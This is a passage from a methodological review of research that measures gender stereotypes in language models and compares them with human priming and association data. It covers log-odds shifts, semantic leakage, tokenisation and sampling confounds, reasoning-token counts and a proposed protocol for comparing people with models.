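| Control | .30 | .60 | 0.5 | −.69 |
| Primed | .60 | .30 | 2 | .69 |

The shift is .69 − (−.69), or 1.39 when calculated from the unrounded values, so the prime multiplied the odds by four. Surprisal gives the same result. The prime lowers the surprisal of *she* by 1 bit and raises that of *he* by 1 bit, for a total shift of 2 bits, which equals 1.39 in natural-log units.

The control matters because *he* is often more likely from the start. Suppose the primed sentence had given .40 for *she* and .50 for *he*. The shift would be ln(.8) − ln(.5) = .47 towards *she*, although the primed sentence alone would suggest that the prime favoured men. Using a ratio also removes anything that changes both pronouns' probabilities by the same factor. If a sentence makes every pronoun ten times less likely, .30 and .60 become .03 and .06, but the log-odds stay the same.

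### Early tests on BERT

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020) applied this idea to ordinary word pairs in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*. They tested BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks. They put a related or unrelated word before a sentence, as in "airplane. I want to become a ___" and "table. I want to become a ___", and compared the surprisal of *pilot* in the blank. They used 2,112 sets of words from the Semantic Priming Project, with 11 sentences for each target.

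Related primes made the target more likely, but mainly when the sentence gave few clues to the missing word. In more predictable sentences, they often made it less likely. One sentence described a young artist who spent many hours a day ___. BERT gave *painting* a probability of .79 after the unrelated prime *champagne* and .10 after the related prime *drawing*, a priming effect of about −3 bits, because *drawing* had become the most likely word for the blank. A gender test therefore needs sentences that give few clues to the target, and primes that could not fill the blank themselves.

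Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), in *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation*, rejected the method because the text around the prime also affects the target's probability. In GPT-3, the log-probability of *race* was −10.27 in "car race", −9.29 in "car, race" and −6.52 in "car-race". They instead measured the similarity between the lists of numbers that represent the two words. Their objection is strong against a single probability but weaker against a shift between primed and control sentences, because the researcher can punctuate both the same way.

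In *Counteracts*, Zhang, Rayz and Pradhan (2023) later tested whether a counter-stereotypical sentence could weaken a stereotype. They put sentences such as "The man worked as a nurse" before "The ___ works as a nurse", using 58 occupations and seven models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. Some models responded mainly to sentences with the same structure as the one they had to complete, and others showed no clear pattern.

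Researchers cannot learn much about stereotypes from this design, even when it works. *Man* is a definitional prime, and the second sentence may well be about the same person. A model that fills the blank with *man* could be referring to that person again or repeating the prime.

Most language models since then predict text from left to right, so the target has to follow the prime, as it does in tests with people. Researchers have also begun to use primes that don't indicate anyone's gender, together with matched controls.

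### From semantic leakage to gender

The newer work grew out of research on semantic leakage, which Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, define as an undue influence of a word's meaning on what a model writes next. For example, GPT-4o continued "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". Gonen and colleagues compared continuations of 109 such prompts with continuations of control prompts that left out the irrelevant concept, such as yellow. The leak rate is the percentage of cases in which the continuation of the original prompt is closer in meaning to the concept than the control continuation is, so 50% means no leakage. Across 13 models and three measures of similarity, the rates ranged from 61% to 86%.

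One explanation is that the model builds a profile of a person, since someone who likes yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this in *Guilt by Association* by splitting the two facts between two people, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Leakage stayed above 50% in all nine models they tested, and four leaked more when the people differed. A profile of one person cannot explain this leakage between two people.

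They then asked whether gendered concepts leak in the same way. They chose 124 concepts associated with women or men, such as *a cosmetics store*, *ballet*, *a hardware store* and *rugby*, and 21 neutral ones, such as *a coffee shop*. The concepts covered shops, activities, occupations, sports, academic fields and life priorities. Each concept appeared in two conditions.

| Condition | Primed sentence | Control sentence |
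|---|---|---|
| Direct | Someone shopped at a cosmetics store. | Someone shopped at some store. |
| Indirect | Someone walked past a cosmetics store. | Someone was walking down the street. |

With four wordings per condition, the 145 concepts make 1,160 prompts. To get the probabilities, Chen and colleagues stopped after the first sentence. They added up the probabilities of *she* and *female* as the next word, with and without a capital letter, did the same for *he* and *male*, and calculated the log-odds shift. The table shows the average shifts; positive numbers mean a shift towards the female words.

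| Model | Direct, female-typed | Direct, male-typed | Indirect, female-typed | Indirect, male-typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.30 | −.57 | .94 | −.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.27 | −.24 | .88 | −.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.23 | −.47 | 1.02 | −.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.19 | −.22 | .81 | −.08 |

All 16 averages fit the stereotype. With the sign reversed for male-typed concepts, the average shift is .81 in the direct condition and .66 in the indirect one, so the primes roughly doubled the odds of the stereotyped gender in both. The shift fit the stereotype for 111 of the 124 concepts in the direct condition and 119 in the indirect one, so the effect did not depend on a few concepts.

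### Why walking past is the sharper test

Most people who shop at a cosmetics store are probably women, so it might be reasonable for a model to assign *she* a higher probability after the direct sentence. Chen and colleagues say that an unbiased model should treat the genders as equally likely here, but that is debatable. People of every gender walk past the shop, so a shift after the indirect sentence is much harder to explain as an inference about the person and is more likely to come from association.

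Some indirect sentences are harder to interpret. Advertisers choose their audiences, so "Someone saw an online ad for a cosmetics store" does carry some information about gender. The sentences about occupations have a more serious problem. After "Someone mentioned a friend working as a midwife", the word *She* would most naturally refer to the friend, so the shift would reflect a stereotype about midwives rather than the effect of an irrelevant word on the gender assigned to "someone". The sentences about shops avoid this problem because they mention nobody else, so separate scores for the six topics would be worth publishing.

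### What the controls leave in

The shifts for female-typed concepts are much larger than those for male-typed ones. This may not reflect stronger stereotypes about women, because even neutral concepts shifted the odds, usually towards the female words. In Llama 3.2 3B's direct condition, the neutral shift was .48. Subtracting it changes the female-typed and male-typed shifts from 1.27 and −.24 to .79 and −.72, which are nearly equal in size. In Mistral's indirect condition, the neutral shift was .23, and the adjusted values are .79 and −.78. In Qwen's direct condition, however, the adjustment makes the shifts even less equal (1.26 and −.15).

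The cause may be that the controls differ from the primed sentences in more than the concept. "Someone was walking down the street" mentions no shop, so "Someone walked past a store" would be a closer match. As in the network test, the overall averages are more reliable than the separate scores because a general offset cancels out.

### Probabilities and written answers

Chen and colleagues also had the models write answers. They added either "The gender of the person is likely" or a question about the person's gender, and collected ten answers to each prompt. This part of the study used nine models: the base and chat versions of the four in the table, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A base model is trained only to predict text, and a chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer users.

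In the indirect condition, female-typed concepts raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the gendered concepts, the indirect effect was 73% as large as the direct one in the written answers, compared with 81% in the probabilities. These percentages are close, and the difference is hard to interpret because the written answers came from a wider set of models.

The two measures also involve different tasks. Asking for the person's gender lets the concept suggest an answer, as it can when human participants choose between keys marked male and female. The next-word measure doesn't involve a question about gender, so it is closer to asking people whether *she* is a pronoun. The shifts in next-word probability are therefore more convincing evidence of association.

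### Wording and grammar

A small change in wording can alter the result. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) reports that replacing an occupation with *person* or *someone* often reversed the direction of the measured bias. Researchers therefore need to test several wordings and score each one separately. *EuroGEST* (2025), a test of stereotypes in many European languages, does this by putting the same sentences in two frames, one ending in "the man said" or "the woman said" and the other in "he said" or "she said".

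Grammar can also favour one target. *Her* corresponds to both *him* and *his*, so after "Someone thanked", its probability covers two constructions ("thanked her" and "thanked her mother"). Comparing *her* with *him* alone would exaggerate the link to women. *She* and *he* avoid this problem. With adjectives, the preceding article can bias the comparison. "The woman is an" favours *emotional* over *gentle* regardless of the stereotype, because *an* comes before vowel sounds.

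In languages with gendered nouns, a noun's ending can produce the priming effect. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes a Dutch design that separates the influence of the ending from that of the stereotype by varying the subject's gender, the profession's stereotype, and whether the noun has a female ending. The study measures a model's internal representations of the sentences, not its probabilities, but the same 5,148 sentences would suit a probability test.

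### Words split into pieces

Language models predict tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. If a model splits *nurturing* into *nurt* and *uring*, the probability of the word is the probability of *nurt* multiplied by the probability of *uring* after it. Using only the first token's probability can be misleading, because a token such as *for* could begin *forceful*, *forgiving* or *forty*. Misra and colleagues avoided split words by using only targets that were single tokens in BERT, which removed some of the words.

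Even when a target word is a single token, the token's probability can overstate the word's. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, point out that most tokenisers attach a space to the front of a word but nothing to the end. The probability of the token *mat* therefore includes cases in which the word turns out to be *matron*. Similarly, if a model splits *manicurist* into *man* and *icurist*, a sentence about a nail salon could raise the probability of *man* just by making *manicurist* more likely.

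The correction is to count the space after the word instead of the one before it:

$$P_{\text{corrected}}(w) = P(w) \times \frac{P(\text{a space follows } w)}{P(\text{a space precedes } w)}$$

If *man* has a probability of .04, a space was certain to come before it, and there is a 25% chance of a space after it, the corrected probability is .01.

Adding up the probabilities of several tokens can also introduce errors. Chen and colleagues counted every token that each model's tokeniser produced for their female and male words. If a tokeniser split *Male* into *M* and *ale*, the male total would include every continuation that starts with the token *M*, such as *Mary*. Publishing the list of tokens would show whether this happened. Reporting how much probability the two totals cover would also help, because a ratio between two very unlikely continuations is weak evidence of what the model would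 normally write.

### Repeated words

Models tend to reuse words already in the text, and this effect can be much larger than that of a stereotype. *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which models completed sentences where a target word was a possible but unlikely ending. In base models, the word's log-probability was 2.11 to 4.12 higher after it had appeared three times in earlier sentences. This made the word roughly 8 to 60 times as probable, while the gendered concepts only about doubled the odds.

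Repetition matters even when the repeated word is not the target. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) cites a finding that models predict human priming less well when the prime and target share function words such as *the* and *to*, and suggests that repetition may affect models more than people. The simplest precaution is to keep *she*, *he* and related words out of the prime and to start a new context for every pair. If overlap is unavoidable, the control sentence should contain the same repeated words.

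### Chat models and hidden probabilities

The chat models that Chen and colleagues tested gave *she* and *he* almost no probability after a plain sentence, probably because they gave most of it to the markers that separate turns in a conversation. The table of shifts therefore covers only base models. The association can remain even when both probabilities are tiny. If *she* falls from .60 to .0006 and *he* from .30 to .0003, the odds are still two to one, although small disturbances can easily change them at this scale. A better approach is to supply the beginning of the model's reply, such as "The person was probably a", and read the probabilities for what comes next.

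Ren and Wang found that chat training can change a model's underlying probabilities as well as what it writes. When models classified a word as living or nonliving several times, repetition strengthened the correct answer in all seven base models. The effect was generally weaker in the eight chat models, and it reversed in two of them. Some evidence also points to a gap between a model's probabilities and what it writes. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, describe an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 tended to complete sentences with stereotypes and then label the same completions as wrong.

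Chat training does not always weaken associations. Gonen and colleagues found more semantic leakage in the chat versions of Llama models than in the base versions. On one measure, the leak rate for Llama 3 8B was 78.1% in the chat version and 69.6% in the base version. Researchers should test both versions, because a base model's score does not reliably predict the chat model's.

Researchers cannot get the necessary probabilities from many commercial models. They can instead collect many answers and count them, as in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), which compares the pronouns that 22 models wrote for stereotyped occupations. Counting is less precise. Even if a model always chose *she* or *he*, and chose each about half the time, a researcher would need around 800 answers to each sentence, primed and control, to estimate the log-odds shift with a standard error of .1.

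Sampling settings can also exaggerate a model's preference for one word over another. Chen and colleagues used a common setting, a top-p of .9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If *he* has a probability of .92 and *she* has .05, the model will write *he* every time. Setting top-p to 1 avoids this.

### Counting reasoning tokens

Probabilities don't provide a response time, but some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Lee and Lai used the number of tokens in this reasoning as a counterpart of response time. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which compares two ways of pairing categories, rather than a prime-target test.

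Each prompt listed the words for two groups and two topics, such as men's and women's names and words about career and family. It then gave a rule, either "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family" or the reverse, and a name for the model to categorise, such as *Steve*. With 16 names, 20 wordings and both rules, the career test had 640 trials per model. The table shows how many more tokens the models used on average when the rule went against the stereotype, with Cohen's *d* in brackets.

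| Model | Career and family | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 29 (.58) | 36 (.53) | 63 (1.05) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32 (.49) | 28 (.42) | 24 (.28) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 (.43) | 14 (.45) | 12 (.37) |
| Qwen-3 8B | 6 (.20) | 19 (.47) | 6 (.20) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −67 (−.64) | −67 (−.74) | −48 (−.56) |

Four models used more tokens when the rule was counter-stereotypical, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer. All five used more when the rule paired flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the method can detect ordinary associations in Claude. Lee and Lai suspect that safety training caused Claude's reversal on gender. Refusals do not explain it, because Claude refused only 13 of the gender prompts. The abbreviation "IAT" appeared in 16% of Claude's reasoning texts, which suggests that it often recognised the test. But the abbreviation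 appeared more often under the counter-stereotypical rules, so recognition does not easily explain why Claude's reasoning was longer under the stereotypical ones.

The analogy with response time holds only if a longer text means the association was harder to process. A model might also write more because an instruction is unusual, because it is discussing fairness, or because its training rewarded thorough answers. The prompt doesn't tell the model to answer quickly, whereas experimenters tell people to do so and keep the SOA short to prevent deliberation. Reasoning tokens record deliberation, or at least text that looks like it, so they are closer to what a person might say while thinking aloud than to a 20 ms delay in responding.

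The o3-mini measurements are also coarse, because the token counts were always multiples of 64 and a difference of 29 tokens is less than half of that. Lee and Lai argue that the rounding affects both conditions equally, which is a fair reason to trust the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

Reasoning can change a model's answer as well as delay it. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models a task in which they assigned words to social groups. Turning on reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.1's average stereotype score from .59 to .18 but barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's. In some models, reasoning helps produce the score, so its length cannot serve as a neutral measure of response time.

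A closer counterpart to the human experiments would put *nurse* or *mechanic* before *she* or *he*, ask the model only whether the second word is a pronoun, and count the reasoning tokens. Because the instruction would be the same for every pair, a strange instruction could not explain longer reasoning after *nurse–he*. But a capable model may need almost no reasoning for such an easy question, which would leave little variation to measure.

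## Comparing a human score with a model score

Abramski and colleagues conclude that people have stronger gender stereotypes than any of the three models they tested. Their "human" score comes from a simulation on a network of people's word associations. No participant responded to *gentle* after *woman* or *man*. The study used human response times only in its validation, and those were for ordinary word pairs.

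The stereotype effect looks much weaker in people's actual responses. In lexical decision, it averaged *d* = 0.16 and was not reliably different from zero. The human network scored about .69 out of a possible .868.

These two numbers conflict less than they seem to. The network score measures how consistently the differences between words go in one direction, and a simulation has no noise. Cohen's *d* compares the average effect with the variation between people, much of which is noise. Suppose the true priming effect is about 3 ms for every pair. In a simulation with an equally small effect on every pair, all the differences would be positive and the network score would be at its maximum. An experiment with 34 people would fail to detect the effect nearly nine times out of ten, given the noise and number of trials assumed earlier for Banaji and Hardin's task.

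There are still several ways to interpret the human score. The simulation may overstate activation, for instance because it lets one-way associations work in both directions. Lexical decision may be too insensitive to detect weak associations. Or the simulation and lexical decision may measure different things. In free association, people produce words and have time to search their memory, while in lexical decision they recognise a word already on the screen. Someone could think of *gentle* a few seconds after reading *woman* without recognising it any faster after 300 ms.

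To help separate these readings, a researcher could pick ordinary word pairs whose activation differences in the human network are as small as those of the gender pairs, and test both kinds of pair in a lexical decision task. If neither kind showed priming, the task would be too insensitive to detect associations of that strength. If only the ordinary pairs showed priming, the network would be a poor predictor of how gender stereotypes affect word recognition.

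### One hundred people and one hundred runs

Comparing the human network with a model's network avoids the problem of response times, because both come from free associations. But the variety in a model's responses depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. If a model gives response *i* the probability $p_i$, then at temperature *T* it chooses that response with probability:

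$$P_T(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model has only three possible first responses to *woman*, with probabilities of .60, .30 and .10. The table shows how often each would appear, on average, in 100 runs.

| Response | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *man* | 78 | 60 | 47 |
| *mother* | 20 | 30 | 33 |
| *gentle* | 2 | 10 | 19 |

At the lowest temperature, *gentle* would appear at most once in more than a third of such datasets, and the network filter would then remove the link. A low temperature therefore probably reduces a model's gender score if stereotyped traits are among its less likely responses, but it raises the score if a stereotyped trait is the most likely response.

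Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, measured the effect of temperature. They gave 490 of the same cues to three models, 100 times each, and counted the different first responses to each cue. People gave an average of 38.4 per cue.

| Model | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 1.5 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 14.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
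| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 6.8 | 16.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Repeated answers from Qwen, the largest of the three models, resembled those of one very typical person more than those of a group. At a temperature of 1, it answered *sand* to *beach* every time, whereas 47% of people gave that answer.

Abramski and colleagues did not report their temperature, and Rodriguez and colleagues say they could not obtain it on request. Abramski and colleagues may have used different temperatures for different models. In their data, Llama3 produced 105,367 different responses and Mistral 41,369, but Rodriguez and colleagues found Mistral more varied than Llama at every temperature they tested. This is only weak evidence, because the two projects used slightly different versions of the models.

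Raising the temperature does not make one model's responses vary like those of a group of people. As Mistral's responses became more varied, they became less like the ones people commonly give. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) reports a similar problem with simulated populations, where high temperatures and unrelated text in the prompt led to more invalid answers but little meaningful diversity. A researcher can run the whole test at several temperatures to see whether the gender score changes. For open models, calculating the probabilities of the responses directly is even better because it removes the randomness of sampling.

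### Networks of different sizes

Words have 26 links on average in the human network but only 8 in Haiku's, and it is hard to say how this affects the gender score. In a sparse network, *woman* and *man* may reach a target only through the same intermediate words, which would push the score towards zero. But a single unusual link can also carry a lot of activation and move the score far from zero in either direction.

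A researcher could test whether sparseness explains the gap between the human score and Haiku's by making the human network as sparse as Haiku's. This would mean keeping only the words the two networks share (roughly 14,300, judging by the overlaps in Abramski and colleagues' first article), discarding human responses at random until each word has about eight links, and running the simulation again. Repeating this a few hundred times would give a range of human scores. If Haiku's score fell inside that range, sparseness alone could explain the gap.

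The simulations may also have run for different numbers of steps, in which case the prime's influence faded more in some networks than in others. The rank-based score would stay the same if all the differences shrank in proportion, but they probably do not, because later steps give more weight to indirect routes, and some differences may change sign. The ranking of people and models is credible only if it holds at several step counts, with every network run for the same number of steps each time.

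### Why 125 differences are fewer than they seem

The 125 differences for each set of targets are not independent, because they share 25 targets and five pairs of primes. This overlap makes the score look more certain than it is, but does not systematically raise or lower it.

A formula for the average of such differences gives a rough idea of the problem. Let $\rho_p$ be the share of the variation that comes from the pair of primes, and $\rho_t$ the share that comes from the target. The equivalent number of independent differences is:

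$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{125}{1 + 24\rho_p + 4\rho_t}$$

If the prime pairs account for 10% of the variation and the targets for 20%, the effective number of independent differences is 125/4.2, or about 30. With no stereotype, scores would then typically differ from zero by about .18 by chance, compared with .09 for 125 independent differences. Llama3's score of .153 for female-typed targets would not be unusual under chance alone.

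A stricter test treats each pair of primes as one unit. If gender made no difference, swapping the labels "female" and "male" within a pair would only reverse the signs of its 25 differences. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/32, or about .03. Abramski and colleagues report *p* < .001 for most of their scores, but five pairs are too few to support that value for a claim about other primes. Adding five more pairs, such as *daughter/son* and *wife/husband*, would allow 1,024 combinations.

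### Safety training and the date of the norms

Developers train chat models to avoid offensive stereotypes, which may change the models' associations. In the 2025 paper, the human network linked *christian* with more pleasant words than *muslim*, while Mistral's and Llama3's networks showed the reverse. Abramski and colleagues suggest that training may have overcorrected. Such training would presumably lower a model's gender stereotype score, but research on semantic leakage found that chat training sometimes strengthens associations. Comparing a chat model with its base model shows the combined effect of all its later training.

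Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Explicit and Implicit Gender Biases*, found that safety training was not the only reason models write more stereotyped sentences than they endorse. They asked five models to fill in sentences such as "X are nurses as Y are surgeons", and then to judge whether the completed sentence was right or wrong. All five showed this gap, including LLaMA-2, which Zhao and colleagues describe as having had no safety training. However, the sentence almost requires two contrasting groups, and *women* and *men* are an obvious choice. The sampling settings also differed between models, so the results are a weak basis for ranking them.

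The human norms date from 2019 or earlier, and most of the participants came from English-speaking countries such as the US and the UK. A model learns from text from many more places and periods. If people's stereotypes have weakened since the norms were collected, the human score is too high for a comparison with the present, and if they have strengthened, it is too low. Researchers could calculate separate scores for participants from different countries and years. If those scores differed from each other as much as human scores differ from model scores, the gap between a model and "humans" would mean very little.

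### Equal scores with unequal differences

Even if a researcher dealt with all of these confounds, two equal scores might not mean equally strong stereotypes. Here are two invented sets of activation differences, where a positive number fits the stereotype.

| Target | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| *gentle* | .05 | .50 |
| *warm* | .04 | .40 |
| *polite* | .03 | .30 |
| *loyal* | .02 | .20 |
| *honest* | −.01 | −.10 |
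| Average difference | .026 | .26 |
| Score (*r*) | .78 | .78 |

The scores are equal because the model's differences have the same ranks and signs as the people's, even though they are ten times as large. If the model's difference for *honest* were −.60 instead of −.10, its score would drop to .30. The model would then seem much less stereotyped than people, although its average difference would still be about six times theirs.

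Researchers should therefore also report the size of the differences, preferably as log ratios. They also need a baseline. One option is to divide the average gender difference by the average difference for ordinary associates in the same network. For example, average log ratios of 0.2 for gender pairs and 2 for pairs like *reef–coral* would give 0.1. The same calculation works for response times, where a 4 ms gender effect and a 40 ms ordinary effect would also give 0.1. The result shows whether gender associations are weak or strong by the standards of each measure, although it does not make activation and milliseconds equivalent.

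### Asking a model to assign the words

Some researchers skip both networks and probabilities and ask the model to pair the words openly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues gave models two names or group labels and a shuffled list of words, and asked them to write one of the two labels after each word. In one example, GPT-4 had to assign seven science subjects and seven arts and humanities subjects to *boy* or *girl*. It gave five of the sciences to *boy* and five of the other subjects to *girl*. The score is:

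$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{arts words given to girl}}{\text{all words given to girl}} + \frac{\text{science words given to boy}}{\text{all words given to boy}} - 1$$

Here the model's score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = .43. A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype for every word, and 0 means no association.

The formula can give an oddly high score when one label gets most of the words. If a model gave *girl* a single arts subject and *boy* the other 13 words, the score would be 1/1 + 7/13 − 1 = .54, higher than GPT-4's. Dividing instead by the number of words of each kind would give 1/7 + 7/7 − 1 = .14, which seems more sensible. Bai and colleagues appear to do this in their worked example, where Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words. They give a score of .29, but their formula gives .35.

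Researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models showed bias on average for 19 of the 21, and all eight linked science with boys. Larger models tended to have higher scores. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 had some of the strongest associations between a Dutch youth language and ethnic names. The effect was smaller, but still present, among words that the model could paraphrase correctly. This check is useful because a model cannot have much of an association with an unfamiliar word.

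Bai and colleagues based their test on the Implicit Association Test but warn against comparing model scores on their test with human scores on the original. The human test measures response times, while the model explicitly assigns each word to a group, and nobody knows how to convert one score into the other. They still make one such comparison themselves, writing that people link *black* with negative words less confidently and less consistently than GPT-4 does. Giving people the same written task would put both scores on one scale, but people would probably guess its purpose and might change their answers as a result.

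### Response times from 800,000 people

In *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues tested whether the distance between two words in a language model predicted how long people took to respond in the gender-career version of the Implicit Association Test. They used 675 variants of 25 models and data from 802,070 people in the UK and the US between 2005 and 2021.

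The large language models had an average correlation of .459 with response times, and the best, a version of Llama 2, reached .659. Word2vec, a much older and simpler method, reached .597. These are absolute values, so they don't show the direction of the correlation. People usually responded more slowly to words that the older models placed further apart, as expected, but they responded faster to words that the large language models placed further apart. Because that is the wrong direction, even a strong correlation is hardly evidence that a large language model shares people's stereotypes.

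Porshnev and colleagues suspect that mixing names and common nouns partly explains the reversal. People responded faster to names such as *Rebecca* than to nouns such as *business*, and the large language models' results also differed greatly between names and nouns. But they write that distances were shorter for names, which would make the correlation positive, so the mixture does not explain the reversal. The difference does show that a model could predict response times by separating names from nouns, without any association between gender and careers.

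One could remove that confound by predicting the difference between a word's response times under the stereotypical and counter-stereotypical pairings, instead of the response times themselves. Testing new words would also help. Porshnev and colleagues got almost identical results when they repeated their analysis on the second half of the participants, but both halves had responded to the same words. With so many participants, each word's average time hardly changes from one half to the other, so the repeated analysis is weak evidence that the result would hold for other names and nouns.

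### Do association scores predict what a model does?

Comparing a model's score with a human score matters most if the model's score predicts how it treats people. Bai and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 a decision after the word task. For example, it wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Across all the stereotypes, each additional point on the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68. Going from a score of 0 to the maximum of 1 would raise a 50% chance to 73%.

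However, both tasks were in the same prompt, so GPT-4 had its own word assignments in its context when it made the decision. It may simply have stayed consistent after linking Julia with weddings. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions also used much the same words as the association test. A more demanding test would run the two tasks in separate conversations.

A model's word associations may not predict how it behaves in tasks. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, trained hundreds of models and found no reliable relationship between associations in their word vectors and biased behaviour. A later paper, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), reports that when both are measured with the same words, the correlations are moderate to high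 for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but low or absent for detecting hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong relationship fell to *r*² = .025 when the association measure used a different set of texts from the task.

More recent results fit this pattern. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, used a model's next-word probabilities to calculate pleasantness scores for 399 words. These scores correlated at .73 with the model's own written ratings. This is good evidence that probabilities can predict written answers, but both measures concerned the pleasantness of the same words, and most of the words were unrelated to social groups.

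When the task is a realistic decision, the relationship can be much weaker. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames. When asked to divide 100 points between levels of social status, the models gave elite surnames between 6 and 62 more high-status points than common ones. The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid whose profiles differed only in surname, and the surname made almost no difference. Models with stronger associations were not reliably more biased in their decisions (*r* = .20), though with only eight models the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from −.59 to .79.

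The studies differ in their tasks as well as in the stereotype. Bai and colleagues made GPT-4 choose between two people with little other information, whereas Abdullah X gave the models detailed evidence about one applicant at a time. Bai and colleagues also found less bias when GPT-4 answered yes or no about a single person. Associations probably matter most when a model has to choose and has no better information. Neither setup quite matches real use, and *Bias in Language Models* (2024) makes the same criticism of many popular tests, which rely on short, artificial texts.

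### A protocol for a fairer comparison

A researcher who wants to compare people and models on gender stereotypes could proceed as follows.

1. Use the same primes, targets and controls for both, and have people rate the words first. Chen and colleagues, for example, checked their gender labels against an older set of word vectors, so their list would need human ratings before a test on people.
2. Give people and models the same task where possible. Free association works for both. If people provide response times and a model provides log-odds shifts, compare which pairs have larger effects, and do not treat the two scores as amounts on one scale.
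3. Record the exact model version, the temperature and other sampling settings, and whether reasoning was on. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning alone can greatly reduce a stereotype score.
4. Match the networks for shared words, number of links and number of steps.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling. Draw a new set of people, a new set of model runs, and new sets of prime pairs and targets, all with replacement. Use the same words for people and the model, rebuild both networks, and calculate the gap between their scores. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps gives a rough interval.
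6. Measure human response times for the same pairs.

The response-time study would need many participants. Suppose each participant makes lexical decisions about all 50 targets twice, once after each word in one of the five prime pairs, such as *woman* and *man*. With the noise assumed earlier, detecting an average effect of 3 ms with 80% probability would take about 870 people, and detecting a 7 ms effect would take about 160.

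Those 870 people would also provide a priming effect for each of the 250 matched comparisons, such as *gentle* after *woman* versus after *man*. About 174 people would contribute to each effect, giving it a standard error of 16 ms. If the true effects varied by about 5 ms from one comparison to another, even a network that predicted them perfectly would show a correlation of only about .30 with the measured effects. A correlation of .20 would therefore be strong support for the network. Researchers should work out the highest correlation they could expect before they collect the data.
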